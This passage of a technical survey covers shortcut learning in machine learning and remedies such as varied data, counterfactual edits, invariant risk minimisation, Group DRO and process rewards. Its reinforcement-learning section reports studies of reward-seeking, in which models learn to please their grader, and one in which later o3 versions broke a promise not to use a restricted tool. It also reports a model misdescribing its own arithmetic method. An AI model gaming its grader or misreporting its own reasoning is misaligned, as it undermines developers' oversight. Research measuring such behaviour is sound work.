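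Salaudeen and colleagues found that on most leading benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also had higher accuracy outside it. They conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method prevents shortcuts. This also weakens the case against the shortcut account, since a shortcut can't explain failures on a benchmark where it still works. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations.

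Tests in which a shortcut fails can show whether a model relies on it, but not how often shortcuts cause failures in ordinary use. If most real changes leave intact the cue a shortcut relies on, the shortcut will seldom cause failures. To estimate how often it does, researchers need to test the model on a representative sample of the conditions it will meet.

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data may also do better on a new test set overall, yet do worse on many of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples automatically. In one case, 1,800 models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether a scan showed any abnormality. Across the models, accuracy on scans from those four collections had a correlation of 0.86 with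 accuracy on a fifth collection of 71,433 scans. On a subset of 55,000 scans from the fifth collection, the correlation was −0.60.

A search for negative correlations might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets using some of the models and tested them on others. They also checked whether the search had just picked out hard or mislabelled examples. The examples that models most often got wrong showed only a weak correlation, and random subsets showed a strong positive one. The subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of a collection of online comments, but only 250 of the 3,929 sketches in PACS.

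These results show that an average can hide a conflict between the two accuracies. The search finds examples where better models do worse, but it does not identify the reason. Certain abnormalities of the lining of the lungs were more common in the X-ray subset than in the full collection (68% against 61%). This is a clue to which patients the better models fail, but it does not show what the models were using.

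## Whether better training data can prevent shortcuts

A feature can become a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data, so the most direct remedy is to change the data to remove the correlation. If the stars and moons had appeared at random positions, a rule based on position would have been right half the time in training, and learning it would not have lowered the loss. The same remedy helped Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, which did better on scans from Indiana when both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

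"Better data" can mean three different things, which the stars and moons make easy to tell apart:

- With more of the same data, the network sees thousands of new pictures, but the stars are still at the top right or bottom left. The position rule still makes no errors.
- With more varied data, the objects can appear anywhere, so position no longer predicts the class.
- With edited data, every picture of a star gets a copy with a moon in the same place, and the reverse. Each position then appears equally often with both classes.

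### More of the same

More data of the same kind can help if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. In the earlier approximation for a linear model, doubling the data raises the number of exceptions from 20 to 40 and lowers the shortcut's share of the margin from 0.79 to 0.65. But if the shortcut has no exceptions, its share stays at 1 no matter how much of this data is added.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They altered test pictures, for instance with geometric masks, blur or a change of artistic style, and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change. The line that best fitted the results was

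attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, the rate falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to about 23% for the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger. Some of this modest gain may come from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many pictures came close to that rate but did not match it. Zimmerli and colleagues credit careful selection of the training pictures for part of DINOv2's advantage.

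Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that more data of a uniform kind will not repair shortcuts in the reasoning of language models. They consider models that earn a reward for the right final answer. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut works, and δ the lowest possible average loss on the others. The expected loss on new problems is then at least

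(1 − η)δ

If the shortcut works on 60% of problem types and the average loss on the rest is at least 0.5, the expected loss is at least 0.2. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples.

However, the proof assumes that the model relies on the shortcut. It shows what such a model will lose, but not that the model would still rely on the shortcut after training on more data. Chen and colleagues make that plausible by also assuming that the core feature adds no information about the reward once the shortcut feature is known. This is close to assuming that the shortcut has no exceptions. If there are exceptions, the description-length argument of Marty and colleagues suggests that enough data of the same kind can make the core rule the better choice.

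The experiments in the same paper don't settle the matter. Chen and colleagues changed a rule in each of 472 maths problems, for example by requiring addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained on final answers, scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 68.0% and 38.1%. The researchers point out that the larger model's score dropped more, but that model did better on both sets. They also compared different model sizes and ways of rewarding the models, not different amounts of data.

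### Twenty background attributes

Training data can be made more varied, but nobody could collect an example of every possible situation. Suppose a picture's background has 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it contains grass or the sky is visible. These give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so even one picture per combination for each of two classes would take more than two million pictures.

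Breaking the correlations takes far fewer pictures. Suppose someone stages N pictures, half of each class, and tosses a coin to decide whether each picture has each attribute. By chance, an attribute will still appear slightly more often in one class than in the other. The difference between its frequencies in the two classes has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and the largest of 20 such differences is typically about twice that. A rule that predicts the class from the attribute with the largest difference is more accurate than guessing by half that difference.

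| Pictures | Combinations that appear at least once | Typical largest gap | Accuracy of the best one-attribute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.7 points | 53.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 2.1 points | 51.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 0.2 points | 50.1% |

With 10,000 pictures, more than 99% of the attribute combinations are missing, yet using the best background attribute to guess the class improves accuracy by only about one percentage point. Choosing the attributes by independent coin tosses also prevents combinations of them from systematically predicting the class. Balancing each attribute separately would not guarantee this, as the code words in the inference example showed.

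The calculation shows that relying on the background no longer helps, but the network could still be wrong on combinations it has never seen. For instance, an animal may be hard to make out against some backgrounds. The person staging the pictures also has to know which attributes to vary. Few people would have thought of a metal token in an X-ray, and even if twenty attributes are varied, a twenty-first could still become a shortcut. Most large datasets are not staged, so their variety depends on what people happened to photograph and put online.

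### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The main test of varied training data is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP classifies a new picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

CLIP coped with new test sets much better than earlier models. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, the newer collection of the same kind, whereas CLIP lost 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. Since more accurate models usually do better on new data too, they measured effective robustness:

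ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new data − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

Here β gives the accuracy we would expect on the new data from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. If models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the new data, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new data has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time. To test the effect of text, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

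The researchers also tried the reverse, training a network on 15 million web pictures with almost no language. The network learned first from the pictures alone, then from labels the researchers made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

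Rewording the phrases or using CLIP's type of loss on ImageNet made little difference. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out dataset size as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause, but they did not establish which of its properties mattered. CLIP might have learned more general rules from varied photographs, or the web collection might have contained pictures like those in the tests.

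### Training on photographs only

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these possibilities for renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. The researchers started from LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million web pictures with text. After labelling 19,000 of the pictures by hand, they trained classifiers to pick out those that were almost certainly photographs or almost certainly renditions. The classifiers selected 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The researchers used the same classifiers to clean the test sets.

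They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, 16 million of them replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

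A model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample. But the random sample also contained ambiguous pictures, such as photographs with drawn elements, which the photograph-only set left out, so the replacement experiment is better evidence that the renditions themselves mattered. Putting 13 million renditions back into the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

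Models trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the comparison models' accuracy on most rendition tests, and increasing the training set from 4 million to 57 million pictures did not close the gap.

This is the clearest known case of domain contamination, in which the training data include the kind of material a test assumes to be new. It differs from having the test pictures themselves in the training data, because a model can become familiar with sketches without having seen the particular ones in the test. An earlier study removed pictures that closely resembled the test pictures from the training set and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that about 11 million renditions had remained in that set.

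The photograph-only model may have failed on drawings because it relied on a shortcut such as fur, but the experiment did not test which features the model used. The model may also have failed because drawings were unfamiliar.

### Does coverage fix the failure or hide it?

Adding drawings to the training data is a fix for someone who needs a system that recognises drawings. It more than doubled accuracy in this experiment, and a rule that works in every condition the task includes is not a shortcut.

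Mayilvahanan and colleagues interpret the same result differently. They conclude that models trained on web data only appear to generalise out of distribution, because their training data already includes images like those in the test. Such a model could have learned separate rules for photographs and drawings, and might then fail on another unfamiliar style.

These readings lead to different predictions about how a model trained on several styles will perform on a new one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on photographs and various combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches. The table shows the models' accuracy on sketches of one group of classes. Every model's training data included photographs of those classes.

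| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that included the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows, even though the model had not trained on the sketches. The model therefore learned something from the variety that transferred to a new style. The rest of the gap supports the more sceptical reading.

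Surprisingly, adding some sketches slightly lowered accuracy (third row). Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a new shortcut, that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. That rule is wrong for every test sketch. When they instead used sketches of things that were not possible answers, the rule could no longer lower accuracy, which rose to 36.9%. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, though, so other differences may have contributed.

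Training on varied styles failed almost completely for the doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes, even though it had seen the other classes in every other style. The neurons that mattered most for doodles also overlapped less with those for other styles. The model seems to have learned partly separate rules for doodles, much as the sceptical reading predicts.

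It has become difficult to test whether current models can handle something new, because their training data, collected from the web, already contains so many kinds of images. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar faults to photographs, but these are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are unlikely to occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

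The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on these distortions overall. This is evidence against the view that success on unusual pictures always comes from having seen the same kind before. However, only the distortions were new, since the original pictures came from ImageNet. The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues think the models probably used background pixels among other cues.

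In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained one model on pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with irrelevant image patches. They suspect that the model improved by using spurious features. Training on the tested condition can therefore raise a score without teaching the intended rule.

### Editing text to reverse the answer

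If researchers know which property should determine the answer, they can change that property in training examples and leave the rest alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the film's rating from 3 stars to 8.

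In the original reviews, the word "horror" went with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to change such words, so a review containing "horror" usually appeared once with each label in the combined data, and the word no longer predicted the verdict.

The table compares models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions.

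| Test | BERT, originals | BERT, half edited | LSTM, originals | LSTM, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% | 59.6% | 92.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% | 65.9% | 82.7% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% | 55.3% | 68.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

The results on edited film reviews are the least informative, because only one model of each pair had trained on such edits. The last three rows are better evidence, because their test data came from sources that none of the models had trained on. However, a third network, ELMo, did slightly worse on Amazon reviews after training on the edits (78.4% against 79.1%).

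Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs for natural-language inference, so training on edited pairs can be compared with training on many more original ones. BERT scored 64.3% on edited pairs after training on 500,000 original pairs, and 67.1% after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited. But the smaller set gave much lower accuracy on original pairs, 73.5% against 90.4%. Editing removed a clue that the large dataset still contained, but the model trained on the smaller set missed other things it could have learned from the larger one.

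That clue was the wording of the hypothesis. A network that saw only hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original test after training on the 500,000 pairs, but 32.4% after training on the edited pairs alone. The second score is slightly below the 34.7% from always giving the most common answer.

Editing training examples can introduce new clues. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The workers who edited the reviews often inserted the same words, such as "great" and "bad", so a model could learn to look for those words and miss opinions expressed in other ways. Adding examples meant to counter one shortcut can also teach another, as it did when BERT was trained on sentences like those in the HANS challenge set.

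Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticise minimal edits for producing simplistic changes. They had a language model make larger edits that reversed a review's verdict but kept some similarity to the original. Training on these edited reviews improved accuracy on film reviews and on text from other sources. In some settings, but not all, it worked better than training on human edits.

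These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. BERT gained less from the edits than the LSTM did, and it already scored 88.3% on the edited reviews after training on 19,000 original ones. Current models have trained on far more text, so they may gain less from this kind of editing.

### More variety in reinforcement learning

Variety can also remove shortcuts in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers or actions and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. In one well-known case, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random would have made running to the right a poor strategy.

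But variety also affects which general strategies a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

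Dividing training among more environments reduces how often a shortcut can earn a reward. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in all 1,000 rounds if that is the only environment, but in only 10 if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

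*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of diversity against starting probability, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

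Variety doesn't necessarily lead to reward-seeking, because doing the task as the designers intended also works in every environment. But variety can't separate the two strategies as long as the grader rewards exactly what the designers want. If the grader makes mistakes, a model that predicts them can earn more than one that does the task as intended. The designers could break the correlation with the coin by moving it, but they can't separate reward from what the grader rewards, because the two are the same thing.

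Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and papers. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that the users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was

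grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader dislikes it

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing copies with opposite beliefs matters because the articles might make a style more common just by mentioning it.

The gap grew from earlier to later versions. It stayed near zero when the articles set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

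To check the method, the researchers measured a different model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after others trained it to exploit its reward. Its average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

These results support the idea that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but they don't show that the variety of training environments is the cause. The later versions of o3 had received more training, and Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number or diversity of environments. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on a few environments and some on many, and compare their grader gaps.

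## Whether a better training objective can prevent shortcuts

Changing the training objective may not help developers who cannot obtain data in which a shortcut fails. A loss that depends only on outputs and labels cannot distinguish two rules that give the same outputs on every training example, even if it penalises errors more heavily or gives some examples extra weight. In statistical terms, the training data do not identify the intended rule. Training can then favour one rule only through a preference, such as one for small weights, or through information that the inputs and labels do not contain.

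*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof that works even for a clock with three hours. The task is to name the next hour, so 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 0. Training covers only 0 and 1. A network that can represent any rule can have zero training error whether it answers 0, 1 or 2 when the input is 2.

A network can keep using a shortcut and memorise the training examples where the shortcut fails, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. We can therefore classify the proposed remedies by what they add to the training data.

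| Method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Margin-control losses | A preference for equal margins |
| Longer reasoning during training | A preference for rules made of repeated steps |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The source of each training example |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | The value of the shortcut feature for every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | The value of the shortcut feature for a smaller, balanced set |
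| Rewarding steps | Grades for the reasoning as well as the answer |
| Gradient-based down-weighting | Validation examples that follow the intended rule |

### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using differences between data sources in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their method, IRM, requires a label for the environment of each training example, meaning the source or conditions it came from. It divides the network into a part φ that extracts features and a classifier w that turns the features into an answer. The objective is

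minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ φ) in each environment e separately

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition means that retraining the classifier on the same features in any one environment would not lower its loss there.

The best-known test uses coloured digits. A network has to classify each digit as below five or not, and 25% of the labels are wrong. *Fishr* (2021) describes two training environments in which the colour, red or green, matches the label at different rates, and a test environment in which it usually doesn't match. The table shows how often each cue matches the label.

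| Cue | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The wrong labels make colour the better cue in both training environments, so ordinary training favours the shortcut even without a simplicity bias.

IRM excludes colour because its reliability varies between environments. A classifier that sees only the colour should be 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. One that sees only the shape should be 75% confident in both. This argument requires a loss that depends on confidence, such as the log loss. With a 0-1 loss, the best way to use colour would be the same in both environments, so IRM would not exclude it.

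In the experiment, ordinary training gave high accuracy in the training environments but below-chance accuracy in the test. IRM did worse in training and better in the test. Because the full condition is difficult to enforce, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ (dRₑ(cφ)/dc)² ], with the derivative taken at c = 1

Changing c makes all the network's outputs more or less confident. If a small change in confidence would lower the loss in one environment, the derivative is not zero and the penalty applies. The researchers set λ to about 91,000 after trying 50 random combinations of settings. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, most of such methods' gains on coloured digits disappear when researchers don't use the test environment to choose the settings.

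Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that IRM can also fail with too few environments. In their linear model, if the shortcut features have d dimensions and there are d or fewer environments, a classifier that uses the shortcut can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower loss than the intended classifier. With more than d sufficiently different environments, the condition rules out the shortcut classifier. The coloured digits have one shortcut feature and two environments, but a background with 20 independent attributes would need at least 21 environments. For nonlinear networks, they proved that a solution can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained network on test data that differ enough from every training environment.

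*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that its performance can fall sharply when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the label, which is when people most need such a method.

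### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, requires more information. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for data in which every example has a label for the shortcut feature as well as the class. In Waterbirds, this gives four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, write the objective as

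minimise over θ: max over g of E_g[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

where θ stands for the network's weights and E_g is the average over group g. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures. A rule that uses only the background has an average error of 5%, but it is wrong on every mismatched picture. A rule that uses the bird and is wrong on 10% of each group has an average error of 10% and a worst-group error of 10%. Ordinary training prefers the background rule, while Group DRO prefers the bird rule.

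This objective works only if the training loss differs between groups, and that difference disappears once a network has memorised the mismatched pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the objective with strong weight decay and early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. If C is 1, a group of 100 gets an extra 0.1 and a group of 10,000 gets an extra 0.01. Training therefore gives more weight to small groups, where good training results are less likely to carry over to new examples.

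The examples in a small group may also be unrepresentative of that group. Jo and colleagues point out that Group DRO protects against changes in group size but not against changes within groups. Their extension also accounts for the worst small shift in the examples within each group, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compared several methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

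| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.1% | 69.1% | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 88.8% | 78.6% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| LISA (blends examples from different groups) | 92.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 86.3% |
| PDE (starts with balanced groups, then adds data) | 92.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| SCER (Park and colleagues' method) | 92.1% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

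On CelebA, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by less than 4. Differences of a few points between the specialised methods are weak evidence that one is better than another, because Park and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers, and scores for the same method can vary between papers. For example, ordinary training scored 72.8% on CelebA's worst group in Puli and colleagues' experiments, ten points higher than in this table.

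SCER acts on the network's internal representation. For each group, it calculates the average activations just before the final layer. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a shortcut direction, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. Park and colleagues derive the worst-group error as

error = Φ((s − c)/2)

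where s and c measure how strongly the classifier uses the shortcut and core directions, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If c is 3 and s is 2, the error is 31%; if s falls to 0, it is 7%. The method lowers s and raises c during training, which again requires group labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network may not need to learn new features to stop relying on a shortcut. They trained a network normally, then assembled a smaller dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group and used it to retrain only the final layer, which takes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. The retrained network performed similarly to one trained with Group DRO, although the balanced dataset was only a quarter the size of the original training set.

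The earlier layers must therefore have extracted the core feature, the bird, even though the final layer gave the shortcut too much weight. The network may have learned to recognise birds before it was trained on the biased data, because researchers usually start with networks pretrained on ImageNet. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on digits stacked above photographs, the networks made almost no use of the photographs, so the earlier layers may sometimes extract little of the core feature for the final layer to use.

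*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested these methods with much less data. Most of its datasets had 800 training examples, with only eight in each group where the shortcut failed. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four of the nine datasets, including the follicles dataset, which has a real shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual teaching |
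|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Tumour tissue; colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicle images; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did badly on the squares and smiles, but it was tested at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on held-out examples, whereas Delzer and Bender had to reuse training examples to keep the comparison equal. In these two tasks, the uncorrected networks already classified all the reused examples correctly, so there was little error left to learn from. On the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training examples, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy in the study.

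Counterfactual teaching alters each picture until the network changes its answer, then has a teacher check whether the correct answer has changed. If the correct answer is still the same, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. This can work even if the shortcut works on every original training example, because the teacher supplies information missing from those examples. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, though a human expert could fill the same role. The other methods had no teacher, so differences in results may not come from the training objective alone.

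### How much group information do the methods need?

Some methods train without group labels and use them only to choose among the resulting models. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes these from methods that need the labels for training. In both cases, the labels supply information about the shortcut. On coloured digits, a colour rule would score 85% on a validation set drawn from the two training environments, while the intended shape rule would score 75%, so selecting models by overall validation accuracy would discard the shape rule.

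Choosing a model by its accuracy on each group can also be unreliable, because some groups have few validation examples. Delzer and Bender had just two in most of the small groups. If one model is right on 80% of a group's examples and another on 50%, the better model will score higher on two examples only about 56% of the time.

The researchers also tried to label the groups automatically with SpRAy, a tool that clusters pictures by the regions that influenced the network's answers. It failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In the worst case, only 20% of the labels for a small group were right. Automatic labelling is least reliable where exceptions to the shortcut are rare and the shortcut is complex, such as a person's gender in CelebA.

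### Ordinary training is hard to beat

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared specialised methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks. None of the specialised methods consistently did significantly better. Another comparison, WILDS, used seven datasets of text, images and molecules. IRM and a method that makes feature statistics more similar across environments did no better than ordinary training on any of them, and both were more than 10 percentage points worse on tumour images.

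*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* found a similar result with chest X-rays from four sites. But with intensive-care records, some specialised methods did slightly better when the researchers added a strong artificial shortcut. In one version, the added feature matched the correct answer in 80% to 100% of training cases, depending on the environment, but in only 10% of test cases.

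Defenders of specialised objectives can argue that the broader comparisons tested the wrong thing, because Salaudeen and colleagues found that the shortcut still works on the test data of most leading benchmarks, where removing it cannot help. Specialised methods gain most on Waterbirds and CelebA, which do include groups on which the shortcut fails. But this argument also implies that developers have a good reason to prefer a specialised objective only when they know that a shortcut is likely to fail and, usually, have labels for it.

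### When features that are not causes help

Removing every feature that doesn't cause the answer can make predictions worse. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks that used tabular data on subjects such as income and health. Models that used all the features did better, both in and out of distribution, than models restricted to causal features. The models with all the features might have used shortcuts that still worked, but Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose hidden confounding as another explanation in *When Shift Happens*.

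Suppose an unrecorded factor U differs between states and affects both a recorded feature X and the outcome Y, with Y = X − 2U.

| State | U | Values of X | Values of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| B | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −2, −1, 0 |
| C | 4 | 4, 5, 6 | −4, −3, −2 |

Within each state, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But a straight line fitted to all nine cases falls by 0.6, so a model given only X will learn the wrong direction. Adding the state's average X as an input fixes this, because the average is always U + 1. The average does not affect a person's outcome, but it identifies the hidden cause, U, and it would also work in a new state where U is 6. Reddy and colleagues showed the same effect with simulated data.

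They also offer a theorem in support of learning different relationships in different environments. It states that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the prediction, E is the environment and I measures shared information. Since the prediction depends only on the features φ(X), this implies that the features carry as much information about Y in the pooled data as they do within an environment. The table is a counterexample. X carries 2.28 bits of information about Y across all nine cases but 1.58 bits within a state, because X also gives a clue to the state. The theorem therefore needs a further condition. The conference version, *When Shift Happens* (2026), still concludes that generalisation under hidden confounding requires relationships specific to each environment. The worked example supports the weaker claim that such relationships can help.

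Reddy and colleagues tested five methods on eight real datasets. The table shows the out-of-distribution accuracy of four of the methods as the researchers added more features.

| Method | Causal features | Plus arguably causal ones | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
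| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the first three methods, most of the gain came from features that may well be causes. Adding the remaining features raised XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered that of the ordinary neural network and Group DRO. These results are stronger evidence against using an overly strict list of causes than for using every available feature. The figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning, such as IRM.

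Defenders of causal features can add that they aim to limit the damage from the worst possible change, rather than to get the best average performance on changes that have already occurred. On a new set of digits, a colour rule would be ten percentage points more accurate than the shape rule if colour matched the label 85% of the time, but 65 points less accurate if colour matched only 10% of the time. The choice between the two rules depends on which change people expect and how much harm a failure would do.

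### Rewarding steps instead of final answers

When a language model solves a problem in writing, a grader can check its reasoning as well as its answer. Outcome rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right, while process rewards also depend on whether the steps are valid. If a shortcut and the intended method give the same answer to every training problem, outcome rewards cannot distinguish them, but process rewards can if the steps differ.

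Chen and colleagues formalise this argument. Their process objective is

Σₜ E[log P(Rₜ = 1 | Zₜ)]

where Zₜ is the model's state at step t and Rₜ is 1 if the grader accepts that step. Their theorem says that no shortcut solution can maximise this objective if the shortcut cannot produce valid intermediate steps. Much of the conclusion is already in that assumption. A model might learn to write steps that a grader accepts while getting its answer in another way, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described column addition when it had used a different method. Chen and colleagues also consider graders with shortcuts of their own, and argue that process rewards still help if the grader and the model do not fail in the same ways.

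The experimental evidence comes from maths problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. The table compares models trained with each kind of reward.

| Model | Outcome rewards, original rules | Outcome rewards, altered rules | Process rewards, original rules | Process rewards, altered rules |
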